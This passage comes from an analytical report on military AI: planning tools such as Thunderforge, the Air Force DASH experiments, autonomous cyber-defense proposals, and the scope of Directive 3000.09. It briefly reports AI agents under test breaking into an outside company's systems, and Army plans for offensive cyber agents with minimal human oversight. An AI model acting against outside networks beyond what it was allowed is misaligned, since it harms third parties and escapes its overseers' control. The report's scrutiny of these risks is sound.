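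Thunderforge relies on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and on software agents, which carry out a series of steps toward a goal. According to the contract announcement, as quoted by MeriTalk, the agents would simulate wargames and "refine proposed courses of action." If so, software would help write a plan and also simulate the enemy that staffs test it against. A plan that relies on the enemy retreating will do well against a simulated enemy that always retreats. A staff could guard against this by having different people, or at least different software, play the opponent.

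Indo-Pacific Command was about to use the project's tools in its annual Pacific Sentry exercise in June 2025, in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, called it the first use of online AI tools there, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025). His remark is evidence that the software had reached a real staff. Neither his remark nor the contract announcement, which describes what the sponsors hoped for, shows that the staff planned better with it.

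### The Air Force's DASH experiments

More evidence is available for shorter plans. In 2025, the Air Force ran three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). It had already divided command and control into the individual decisions that battle managers make as they direct forces during an operation. Each DASH tested software for one of these decisions at an unclassified site in Las Vegas, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*.

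In DASH 2, held in July, six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to build their tools. The developers watched crews work without help, then designed software to pick the best available weapon against an identified target. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that evaluators at the end compared crews using the software with crews working without it. A DefenseScoop reporter who watched part of the event described faster decisions and a fuller picture of the battle.

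DASH 3 followed in September with American, Canadian and British operators. It had the wider task of generating complete courses of action for problems such as a long-range strike or moving aircraft from a damaged base. Henley gave the official results in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Colonel John Ohlund, whose team led the experiments, supplied most of the figures for both events, and Henley works in Air Force public affairs, so these accounts come largely from the people responsible for the program.

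Major General Robert Claude, who also worked on the program, gave a less flattering description of DASH 2 to reporters, which appears in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, repeated yet another figure from Ohlund. The published results are hard to reconcile:

| Event and account | Speed and number of options | Quality |
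|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, Breaking Defense | Software sped up planning sevenfold | No more mistakes than people made |
| DASH 2, Henley | Software took under 10 seconds and gave 30 times as many options | Accuracy "on par" with people |
| DASH 2, Claude in Breaking Defense | People: 3 options in about 16 minutes. Software: 10 in about 8 seconds | Some of the software's options would not work |
| DASH 2, Ohlund in Collins | Software was 16 times faster | Options ranked by situation and commander's intent |
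| DASH 3, Henley | People: about 19 minutes. Software: under one minute | People: 48 percent workable. Best software: 97 percent |

By Claude's numbers, the software was 120 times faster at producing a set of options and 400 times faster per option. Ohlund's figure for the same event was 16 times. The two officers also described the task differently. Claude spoke of detailed courses of action for striking a group of targets, whereas in the official account the task was matching weapons to targets, and courses of action were left for the next event. Different ways of counting might explain the gap, but none of these ratios can be taken on its own as the speed of military AI.

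The accounts of quality conflict less than they seem to, because software can match people's accuracy and still produce bad plans if people produce bad plans too. Claude said the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, and attributed them partly to the two-week deadline. In one case Henley reported, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

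Software can also produce more options than people have time to review. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70 percent were valid, 90 of the 300 would be invalid. A battle manager who spent 30 seconds on each would need two and a half hours to read all 300. In practice, people would look at the few that the software ranked highest, so the ranking would largely determine which one they chose. Any tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking would add to the software's influence.

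### How far to trust the 97 percent

In DASH 3, the best software tool scored 97 percent, while human crews typically scored 48 percent. That doesn't establish a decisive win for the software, because a fair comparison would set the best tool against the best crew, or the average tool against the average crew.

Ohlund gave further caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately put people under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background material. People tended to forget it under pressure, while the best software retained it. The company behind the winning tool had also converted its spreadsheets and written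 instructions into a form the software could use, so the tool's score reflects a good deal of human work done beforehand.

The experiment also left out some of what makes planning difficult. The simulation could not fully include weather, so organizers added closed airfields and delays by hand. The crews used unclassified approximations of their usual networks and data. Henley reported that Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the software's answers "about 80% solutions," good enough to build on but not finished. Her description may be more useful than the 97 percent figure, because she had to turn the output into a plan. A plan can be "viable" and "tactically valid," the qualities the Air Force reported, and still be a poor choice.

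The result still has some value, even though stress made the comparison unfair to people. Wars also produce unfamiliar problems, tired staffs and too many documents, and software that copes with them would be valuable.

Generating a course of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that forces can carry out, according to Breaking Defense. If software performed each step with 97 percent reliability, and errors were unrelated and nobody caught them, about 67 percent of plans would be free of errors (0.97 multiplied by itself 13 times). The calculation illustrates the risk of automating the whole chain and is not a forecast. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that the aim was to plug such programs into a larger command system, not to replace planners.

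The Air Force has since begun to join the steps together. In May 2026, it ran a two-week wargame that combined several tools (DefenseScoop, *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). Ohlund said early trends showed much faster decisions, though his team was still analyzing the data (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) covers a further DASH in September. According to the U.S. Air Force, a Space Force member led a mixed crew in that event, and the organizers also tested a way to buy software that would get it to the forces quickly.

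### Reported use against Iran

Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, said an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. He said necessity had led the service to apply whatever machine learning tools were available (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*).

Conley was in a good position to judge, but his organization had also chosen to use the tool. Knowing how many aircraft the tool saved would require an estimate of how many the command would have lost without it. His comment about necessity is easier to accept and matters more for scrutiny. In DASH, officers compared tools with people and then declared the tools unready. A unit at war has a strong reason to use an imperfect tool if the alternative seems worse, and it has little time to run a comparison first.

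### Command outside headquarters

As their sponsors describe them, Maven, Thunderforge and the DASH tools all give their output to people, so they fit the premise. But command software does not have to stay in a headquarters, and several of the Board's proposals would place it outside one.

Command from an unmanned aircraft is the clearest example of command-level AI in motion. The Defense Science Board suggested that unmanned aircraft could take over several jobs from crewed ones in areas that are hard to reach, including refueling, early warning, surveillance and "command." An unmanned aircraft that directed other aircraft would do the work of a headquarters, but an enemy could shoot it down or cut it off from higher command.

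The Board's unmanned aircraft for small ground units would make lower-level command decisions. Squads would request tasks through an app or by voice, and would not need to set routes or monitor the aircraft. If two platoons asked for radio jamming at once and only one suitable aircraft was in range, the aircraft would settle among themselves which platoon went without. A staff officer would ordinarily make that decision. The Board required communications with people when lethal force was involved, although people can also be killed because their platoon was denied jamming.

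The Board proposes swarms of hundreds or thousands of cheap machines that would receive little more than a "go" order, with no obvious commander below the level that gives it. In one example, small drones wait across a contested area until they detect an enemy radio, then fly into it and explode. If the radio falls silent before a drone reaches it, the drone treats it as destroyed by another drone and resumes waiting. This rule, rather than a computer assigning targets, determines which drones attack, so the engineers who wrote it made part of the commander's decision long before the battle.

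These examples show that command software need not be at rest, but they do not show that much of it is in motion today. They were proposals from 2016, and most of what the armed forces use is probably still software on a headquarters screen.

Direct connections between headquarters software and machines are a more immediate challenge. According to Bloomberg Government, Feinberg's memo made AI-enabled decisions central to the Pentagon's ambition to link sensors with "shooters," the forces that attack. Defense One noted that Lattice, Anduril's contribution to Thunderforge, already combines data from drones and other sensors for use in combat. Neither fact proves that any of this software gives orders to a weapon without a person in between. But a link that carries a drone's pictures to a headquarters can often carry instructions back, and whether a person has to approve them may then depend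 on a software setting.

### What the spending figures can tell us

Spending is a weak guide to how command AI divides between software and machines. The Defense Science Board reported that US defense spending on unmanned aircraft had reached almost $3 billion in 2016. Its air-planning project would have cost $25 million a year, less than one percent of that. But this compares a whole fleet, most of it flown by remote control, with research on a single planning tool. The Board put the cost of another research challenge, an annual contest between swarms, at the same $25 million a year.

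The newer projects do not allow a better comparison. The Defense Innovation Unit did not disclose the value of the Thunderforge contract, according to Defense One, and funding for a program of record such as Maven can cover maps, data storage and training as well as AI. Even complete figures would be a poor measure of influence, because planning software is cheap to copy. Officials or legislators who chose what to examine by budget size would tend to look at the aircraft first.

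### How far the premise holds

The premise is probably true of the American command software that officials have described publicly since 2025. Maven puts information on a map, Thunderforge drafts and tests plans for a staff, and the DASH tools suggest options to battle managers. The evidence covers a few prominent programs in one country, and secret programs might differ, but the general pattern matches the Board's 2016 prediction.

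This may not be a lasting feature of command AI, though. The Board expected its air-planning software to handle a mix of crewed and unmanned aircraft, so a single tasking order could put the same program in both categories. If an order covered 200 aircraft with pilots and 50 that accept their missions directly from the network, the software would advise the pilots of the 200 but be part of a system in motion for the 50. For those 50, the last person able to question the order would be whoever approved the whole plan.

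## Cyber defense software that acts on its own

Software that defends a computer network is autonomy at rest, but it acts on its own decisions instead of advising people. It can close a connection directly, without needing an aircraft or a staff officer to carry out the decision.

Advisory software differs from software that acts on its own in what happens when nobody responds. If a program only recommends blocking a connection, the connection stays open until an analyst acts, whereas a program that acts on its own closes the connection, which stays closed until someone reopens it. Some Army cyber software is clearly advisory. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026) describes two tools, NimbusAI and GuardianGPT, that let soldiers query huge stores of network data in ordinary language. The tools identify a threat, and the soldier decides how to intercept it. The Board wanted software that would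 also intercept the threat.

### Why the Board wanted autonomy here

In 2016, the Defense Science Board judged that attackers were beating defenders day to day in both government and business. It attributed many break-ins to neglect, such as leaving known flaws unpatched. Defensive tools mostly looked for previously used attack methods, and many were not connected to one another. Experts typically arrived after a break-in to remove the malicious code and work out who was responsible, which left the attacker free to choose the time and place.

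The Board thought better routine security would not be enough because sophisticated attacks "take place much faster than human decision cycles can address." It also considered perfect security impossible, since networks are complex, change constantly and have unpredictable users. Defenders therefore had to manage attacks as they happened, at any hour. Missile defense also requires speed and endurance, and the Board concluded that there might be no alternative to autonomy in such missions. People would often do little more than start the system and oversee it.

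Commanders still make the case for automatic response. In August 2026, Lieutenant General Thomas Hensley, who leads the Air Force's cyber forces, said that AI models had cut the time needed to scout a network and write attack code from months or years to minutes and seconds, according to ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Cyber Reveals Plan to Fight Hastening Cyberattacks*. But his figures describe how fast an attacker can prepare. An intruder who prepares in minutes may still spend days inside a network, which gives an analyst time to think during that part of the attack. The case for automatic response is therefore strongest for the steps that take seconds.

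When the Board did its study, the intelligence community already ran a system called Tutelage, which protected the Defense Department's main unclassified network in real time. It inspected more than 3 million packets (the small units into which networks divide data) a second, or about 260 billion a day. The Board credited Tutelage with preventing hundreds of millions of attacks over five years. Even 200 million would average more than one a second, too many for people to have approved each response.

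The Board did not explain what it counted as an attack or say how many attacks got through, so the total is a better measure of Tutelage's workload than of its success. It is also unclear whether Tutelage was autonomous in the Board's sense, since a filter that blocks whatever matches a list is only automated. The Board called Tutelage a foundation and proposed building a system on it that would choose among responses.

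### How the automated response would work

Zenko, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, considered automated cyber response the most notable of the Board's ten demonstration projects. As the Defense Science Board outlined it, the system would work in this order:

1. Sensors watch three kinds of network. "Blue space" is the defender's own. "Grey space" belongs to an unwitting third party whose machines the attacker is using. "Red space" belongs to the attacker or supports the attack, and the Board wanted some sensors "deeply buried" there.
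2. Software uses the sensor data to generate options for stopping the attack before it does its damage.
3. The software compares each option with American law, policy and the powers of the agencies involved, which experts have compiled as rules that it can read.
4. It ranks the options that would stop the attack without breaking a rule.
5. If there is a permitted option, the system carries it out. The target might be the malicious code, the machines it runs on, the channel through which the attacker controls it, or "the effectiveness of the operator."
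6. If every option breaks at least one rule, the system flags the conflict, and someone has to find a workaround or request a waiver.

In its seventeenth recommendation, the Board asked US Cyber Command to lead the work with the CIA, the FBI, the National Security Agency, DARPA and security companies. It estimated the cost at $50 million a year for two to three years. It wanted a limited demonstration within one year and full operational capability within three. The team would test the design against past attacks on American targets, then gradually extend its use, working with lawyers and policy officials and keeping unintended consequences to "acceptable levels."

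This project fits the Board's concept of autonomy better than planning software does because the engine would have explicit authority to carry out an option. Applying the concept to planning software requires arguing that discarding options counts as a delegated decision.

### Whether software can apply the legal limits

Suppose an intruder is copying files from an Army network through a server in a foreign hospital. The defense software generates three options: block the hospital's address at the edge of the Army's network, shut down the hospital's server, or disable the machine in a third country from which the intruder is giving orders. A rule such as "act only on Defense Department networks" is easy to encode and leaves only the first option. A rule against disproportionate harm to civilians is much harder to encode, because the software would have to identify the server as a hospital's,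 determine what the hospital uses it for, and compare the harm from an outage with the harm from losing the files.

Autonomous cyber defense software would also have to determine which law applies. Liivoja and Väljataga (2021), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, a volume from NATO's cyber defense center in Estonia, point out that such software may have to work in and out of armed conflict, and whether or not the state has a right of self-defense. Sensors cannot measure these conditions, and a government often takes days to decide whether it considers itself under armed attack.

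Liivoja and Väljataga think it is a mistake to ask whether a machine can obey the law, because legal duties fall on people, states and international organizations. If software cannot make an assessment that the law requires, people have to make it in advance, intervene while the system is running, or restrict the system to conditions in which the problem is unlikely to arise. They also observe that having a person second-guess every step would defeat the purpose of the autonomy. A very fast defense would therefore have to rely mainly on advance decisions and restrictions.

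Under the Board's outline, the system has to consult someone only when every option breaks a rule, so the people who write the rules would settle most cases in advance. If an option is permitted but unwise, the system can go ahead with it. If no option is permitted, the system has to request a waiver, which brings back the human delay it was built to avoid. The Board conceded that the search for options might come too late to stop an imminent attack, though it could help defenders prepare for the next one. An official who did receive a request in time might have seconds to decide, with little information beyond the options the software had found.

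### On a third party's network

Blocking traffic at the edge of one's own network affects other people only indirectly. Acting in grey space directly affects an owner who has done nothing wrong and may not know that an attack is passing through. Yet the Board wanted the United States to be able to place sensors in all three kinds of network, "unilaterally" as well as with partners. Placing a sensor in a foreign company's network without permission is an intrusion even if the system never responds to anything.

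Liivoja and Väljataga explain that cyber operations are most likely to break international law by violating another state's sovereignty, which can happen without intent. If American software enters a hospital's network in the wrong country by mistake, it is still a breach. They take the rule from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study by legal experts and not a treaty, so a government could dispute it, though the hospital's owners would have a grievance either way.

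An attacker could exploit autonomous cyber defense software by routing an attack through a hospital or a neutral country's ministry, hoping to provoke a response that embarrasses the defender. A human analyst could also be deceived, but a system that responds in milliseconds could make the same mistake many times before anyone noticed. In July 2026, AI agents under test broke into an outside company's systems, which shows that the risk to outsiders is real.

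### Where defense becomes attack

The Defense Science Board expected protection missions to raise fewer policy issues than offensive lethal systems because they are largely defensive. That is reasonable for a firewall, but the Board also listed targets for automated response that lie well beyond a firewall. Disabling a control server abroad may be meant as defense, but the server's owner would see it as an attack. The Board also called for "a global clandestine infrastructure" for deploying its defensive options, which could presumably deliver offensive ones too. Elsewhere in its report, it asked readers to imagine an autonomous system controlling a "rapid-fire exchange of cyber weapons and defenses," including the discovery and use of previously unknown software flaws.

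Liivoja and Väljataga come close to reversing the Board's judgment. They argue that autonomous defenses that reach into an adversary's network raise the most complicated legal issues, because the software identifies the threat, traces its source, and chooses how and when to respond. In their view, offensive cyber tools may be less troublesome, because states generally build them for a single operation and lawyers can study the target and likely effects beforehand. The two positions are compatible if read narrowly, because the Board was comparing cyber defense with lethal weapons, while Liivoja and Väljataga were comparing it with cyber offense. Even so, a system's defensive purpose is not a good reason to expect its legal issues to be simple.

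If both sides had such a system, the conflict could also escalate, because each side could treat the other's response as a new attack and respond in turn. Defenders had little experience of this in 2016. Most war games did not include contests between autonomous systems and systems designed to counter them, according to Nextgov's *The Most Militarily Decisive Use of Autonomy You Won’t See* (2016).

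The Army is now also seeking AI agents for openly offensive use. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) reports that The Intercept uncovered the plans in documents the Army had sent to potential contractors. The Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, a defense nonprofit developing the software with the Army, states on its project page that the agent must operate "with minimal human oversight." Experts warned that such agents could pass through civilian networks, such as a water utility's, on the way to a target. It is not known whether the program has produced a working tool, and Army Cyber Command did not answer questions about how it would prevent unintended damage.

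### The legal debate

International lawyers have mostly discussed cyber operations and autonomous military systems separately, which Liivoja and Väljataga find odd because the two subjects have so much in common. The United Nations experts who discuss lethal autonomous weapons have "studiously avoided" the idea of an autonomous cyber weapon, and Directive 3000.09 also excludes cyber capabilities. A UN group on information security noted only that autonomous features could make technology less predictable and cause mistrust.

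Yet cyber tools tend to be autonomous, because programmers write them in advance to work by themselves. Stuxnet, a self-spreading program that came to light in 2010, needed human help to get into the computers of an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. It then manipulated data there without instructions from its makers, and it is widely believed to have wrecked centrifuges. Liivoja and Väljataga call it arguably the first highly autonomous weapon, depending on what counts as a weapon. The claim also depends on their definition of autonomy, which covers any system that performs a task without real-time human interaction. Stuxnet might count only as automated under the Board's stricter test.

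The main disagreement is over whether existing law is adequate. Liivoja and Väljataga think it largely is. The law of state responsibility often does not require intent, so a government cannot escape responsibility simply by pleading that its software did something unexpected. Proving which state was behind an operation is harder, but this is true of all cyber operations. Criminal law fits less well because war crimes usually require intent or knowledge, while the people behind a program that goes wrong are more likely to have been careless or reckless. There may also be dozens of them.

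Pessimists reply that such software is too unpredictable and too hard to explain, especially during a fight, for anyone to be confident of using it lawfully. Both sides could be right, since a state can be clearly responsible for harm it could not prevent, though holding it responsible afterward would do little to help the hospital.

AI may also change which harms a state can claim it did not foresee. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) observes that software can model how damage to one network would spread to electricity, water or telecommunications. A government that has such software will find it harder to claim that a blackout was unforeseeable. Other governments will face the same questions. Australia, for example, is investing in autonomous cyber capabilities while committed to upholding international law in cyberspace,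 according to *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*.

### DARPA's two contests

In August 2016, as the Board's report was coming out, DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. Without human help, seven computers found flaws in programs written for the contest, patched their own copies and attacked their opponents' copies. This was an early public demonstration that software could do all these things in one continuous process, though in an artificial setting.

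The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025, used real open-source software, on which much critical infrastructure depends. The rules again prohibited human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second. Entrants scored points for finding flaws, proving they existed and fixing them correctly, with rewards for speed and accuracy.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports the results of the competition's final. Organizers planted 63 flaws in 54 million lines of code. The seven finalists' systems together found 54 of them (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent). In the semifinal a year earlier, systems found 37 percent and patched 25 percent. The finalists' systems also found 18 flaws that the organizers had not planted and supplied patches for 11 of them. They took an average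 of 45 minutes to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152.

These impressive numbers are combined scores, so no single system necessarily did as well. The contest also tested a different task from the one the Board had in mind. Nobody was attacking the software at the time, and 45 minutes would be slow for stopping an intrusion already under way. The real flaws went to the code's maintainers, who could review a patch before using it. No system had to decide whether it was allowed to act on someone else's network. The contest is good evidence that software can find and repair flaws without help, but it provides almost no evidence about steps 3 to 6 of the Board's outline.

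### What the military allowed in 2026

Cyber Command requested $138 million for its main AI program for fiscal 2027, up from $5 million the year before (Jamison, 2026, *CYBERCOM Seeks Funding Increase for AI-Driven Operations*). The request covers training, data analysis and mission planning as well as faster responses to threats, so it doesn't show how much the command intends to spend on software that acts on its own.

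Army Cyber Command has been more open about what its agents may do. Since April 2026, it has trained AI agents for particular jobs on its cyber teams, and people check their work every day. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in August that the command had not let any agent "assume risk on their own behalf," according to TechRadar's *US Army’s AI agents are learning real cyber jobs*. In October, he said that a human was still in the loop for all the work, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), but that he expected to loosen the limits as agents proved themselves.

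The Army's Project Griffin comes closest to the Board's proposal. It grew out of an April 2026 exercise that brought 14 cybersecurity executives to the Pentagon, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*. The organizers asked the executives how to respond to thousands of simultaneous autonomous attacks, according to AFCEA, a military communications and electronics association. The Army then received 108 submissions for Griffin in a week. *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026) names Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology as the two winners. Their pilot's combined value of $2.6 million, reported in ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*, is a small fraction of what the Board wanted to spend.

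Griffin is also less ambitious than the Board's project. It would defend the Army's part of the department's network, using seven kinds of action that range from temporary firewall blocks to patching flaws. DefenseScoop reported that administrators must be able to set "confidence thresholds," the minimum confidence the software needs before it takes a given level of action. They must also have an "undo" function and a "master kill switch" for stopping pending actions at the higher levels. The Army also wants an automatic audit trail, according to SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats*.

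The thresholds matter because mistakes do more harm when software acts on its own. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said that the Army's existing monitoring software detects malicious activity with a success rate of about 90 percent, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. That figure leaves out false alarms. If a network had a million events a day, of which 100 were malicious, software that caught 90 percent of the attacks and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of everything else would raise 90 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. The false alarms would waste part of analysts' day if the software only advised them, but would cut off about 1,000 legitimate users if it acted on its own. A higher threshold would spare many of those users but let more attacks through.

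An undo function can remove a mistaken firewall block, but by then a unit may have lost access to its supply system for an hour. A kill switch can stop only actions that the software has not finished, so operators have little time to use it when the software is fast.

MeriTalk reported that Pugh called autonomous response within limits set by a human operator "something we haven't done." If the Board's schedule had begun in 2016, a full capability would have existed by about 2019. Secret programs may have gone further, but the Army, at least, was only starting in late 2026. Lack of trust seems to be one reason for the delay. Brian Hermann, a cyber official at the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the department's network, wants AI to make some defensive decisions "on-the-fly." But he said in June that the department was not ready for this at scale, partly because an adversary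 could corrupt or hijack the software, according to MeriTalk's *DISA Cyber Chief Sees AI Taking Over Up to 80% of Routine*.

### Software that is more than an adviser

Autonomy at rest can do more than give advice, since cyber defense software can act on its own. Even if command-level AI is mostly at rest, therefore, a person may not be making the decisions. Anyone who wants lighter rules for software because people approve its output has to show that people approve that particular system's output before it takes effect.

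Cyber defense is a special case in that its whole environment is digital, so software can act there directly, whereas an air campaign plan does nothing until people or machines carry it out. Much of what cyber software does is also minor, and each firewall block doesn't need the review that a missile launch does. But the more ambitious parts of the Board's proposal involve command decisions. Choosing to disable a server in another country means selecting a target, weighing harm to outsiders and risking retaliation, even though the weapon and the target are both software.

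Hermann's plan for introducing AI shows that software can go from advising people to acting on its own with little change to the software itself. At first, people would review and approve each response rule the software wrote. Once they were comfortable with the results, they would let some rules take effect automatically. The software could stay on the same server and write the same rules throughout, and it would be autonomy at rest both before and after the change.

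## Which systems the rules on autonomous weapons cover

The second premise is that the strictest rules apply to weapons, which would leave command software under lighter ones. In the United States those rules are in Directive 3000.09. Governments have been discussing limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years, and many states have a separate legal duty to review new weapons. In each case a definition determines which systems the rules cover, and none of the definitions uses the Defense Science Board's two categories.

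### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Defense Department issued the directive in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023 with the current text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a treaty on such weapons, judged that the new version did not radically change the policy. Another revision may be coming. In June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Formosa Deportiva, *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. That period ended in early September, but no replacement seems to have become public by late November, so the 2023 text is still the one to test.

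Under the directive, an autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." It still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon system attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. On its own, it can still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize selected targets, time the shot, and steer the munition at the end of its flight.

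Both kinds of weapon must be designed to leave the people who command and use them "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive does not define what level is appropriate, but it can't require someone to approve every target, because it permits weapons that select their own targets. A commander who decides where to send such a weapon, for how long, and against what type of target might well satisfy the standard.

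The rules require engineers to check that a weapon's hardware and software meet their specifications and do the intended job, and then to test the whole system in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon should complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or seek further instructions. It must be robust against failures that could cause unintended attacks and against takeover by outsiders. Any AI in the weapon must also be consistent with the department's ethical principles for AI (DefenseScoop, 2023).

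Some weapons need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. They consider the design, the test results or plans, and the legal review. The deputy secretary can waive this process when the military need is urgent, but cannot waive the legal review.

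The directive exempts four groups of weapons from senior approval, though not from the design and testing requirements:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect crewed bases, ships or vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, as long as they aim at objects such as missiles and not at people;
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect drones and robotic vehicles on operations, with the same restriction to objects;
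- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

The directive does not apply at all to cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, or unexploded ordnance. Most of these exclusions were in the original version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012).

An official who wanted to know what a new system needs could therefore work through the directive like this:

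1. If the system is not a weapon system, or is on the list of exclusions, the directive does not apply.
2. If it is a weapon system and an operator always selects the targets, it has to meet the design and testing requirements but does not need senior approval.
3. If it can select targets itself, but fits one of the exemptions for defense or for non-lethal force, the result is the same.
4. In all other cases the three officials have to approve it twice, unless the deputy secretary grants a waiver.

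Only systems that reach step 4 face the strictest rules. A drone that searches for tanks and attacks any it finds would reach that step. The armed aircraft that the Board proposed for squads and platoons probably would not if a soldier selected each target, even though they would kill people.

### Four systems under the directive

The Board's undersea minefield meets the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system because its vehicles would recognize and attack ships without anyone approving each attack. None of the exemptions fits, since the minefield would wait in a chokepoint for passing warships rather than defend a base or a vessel. But the directive also excludes "mines," so it does not apply if Navy lawyers classify the vehicles that way. If they classify them as small armed submarines instead, senior officials have to approve them twice.

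There is a reason to exclude mines. A traditional sea mine explodes when a ship's noise or magnetism passes a threshold, and navies had long experience with such devices before anyone wrote a policy on autonomy. That reason is weaker for a vehicle that identifies a particular class of ship and pursues it.

An unarmed surveillance drone falls under the exclusion for unarmed platforms even if it plans its own route, chooses what to look at and flies for two days without instructions. Its status is less clear if it shines a laser on a truck to guide another aircraft's missile. The drone still carries no weapon, but the missile would miss without it. One could argue that the drone and the missile then form a single weapon system, and the exclusion does not settle whether they do.

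A program that ranks targets for a headquarters staff is software that runs on a server and produces only a list. On a plain reading, it is not a weapon system, so the directive does not apply. It also doesn't "select" targets, because the 2012 glossary treated selection as the determination that a target is to be engaged, and a building at the top of the list is only a candidate until an officer decides to attack it.

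The automated cyber response that the Board wanted would select a target and act against it without anyone's approval, which makes it much more autonomous than the ranking program. The directive nevertheless excludes cyberspace capabilities by name, which produces an odd result when two systems have the same purpose. An autonomous weapon that jams a radar with radio energy is covered because the directive includes non-kinetic force, although it does not need senior approval because non-lethal force is exempt from that requirement. The directive does not cover a program that breaks into the radar's computer to switch it off.

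| System | The Board's category | Does the directive apply? | Is senior approval necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undersea mine that recognizes and attacks ships | In motion | Not if it counts as a mine | Only if it counts as some other weapon |
| Unarmed surveillance drone | In motion | No | No |
| Program that ranks targets for a staff | At rest | Probably not | No |
| Automated cyber response | At rest | No | No |

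Two of these systems are in motion and two are at rest, and the directive may not apply to any of them. The directive mainly distinguishes armed systems from unarmed ones, with exceptions in both directions that owe more to history and to the division of work between Pentagon offices than to how dangerous a system is. This distinction matches the Board's only to the extent that weapons have to be physical and planning software does not. A surveillance drone is in motion, but it falls on the unregulated side because it is unarmed. It would therefore be wrong to claim that the United States regulates autonomy in motion strictly and autonomy at rest loosely.

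### Whether targeting software is already covered

A serious alternative to the plain reading is that the ranking program is part of a semi-autonomous weapon system. The definition of such a system includes "cueing potential targets to operators" and prioritizing targets, which is close to what targeting software does. The Pentagon's dictionary of military terms also defines a weapon system broadly, as one or more weapons with "all related equipment" and even the personnel needed for self-sufficiency. If a headquarters program finds targets for a missile battery, it looks like related equipment, and the program and battery would together make up one semi-autonomous weapon system.

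The wording gives this reading some support but also limits it. The directive lists cueing and prioritizing as functions that a *weapon system* may perform, so performing them does not by itself make a program a weapon system. The phrase about priorities refers to targets that an operator has already selected, whereas a ranking program usually ranks candidates before anyone has selected them. The dictionary's reference to self-sufficiency matters most. A missile battery needs its launcher and its fire-control computer to work, but it can fire at coordinates from any source, including a soldier with a map. A program that is only one possible source of coordinates is therefore hard to describe as something the battery requires.

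Whether software counts as part of a semi-autonomous weapon probably depends on how it is connected to the weapon. A ranking tool in a ship's combat system that feeds the ship's own missiles very likely counts. A tool like Maven, which presents candidates to many different staffs who may use aircraft, artillery or no weapon at all, is much less likely to count. The directive gives no rule for headquarters programs with a direct data link to a particular battery, which fall between these two cases. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need an update because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

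Under the broader reading, a program that counts as part of a semi-autonomous weapon would have to meet the standard of human judgment and undergo realistic testing. Both would be real gains, but semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior approval, the most demanding part of the directive. That approval would still be required only if the program and weapon together could select and attack targets with no operator in between.

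Public statements suggest that the department applies the broader reading only to a limited extent. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets," according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The official was denying that these technologies are autonomous weapons, but the statement leaves open whether any of them are part of semi-autonomous weapons.

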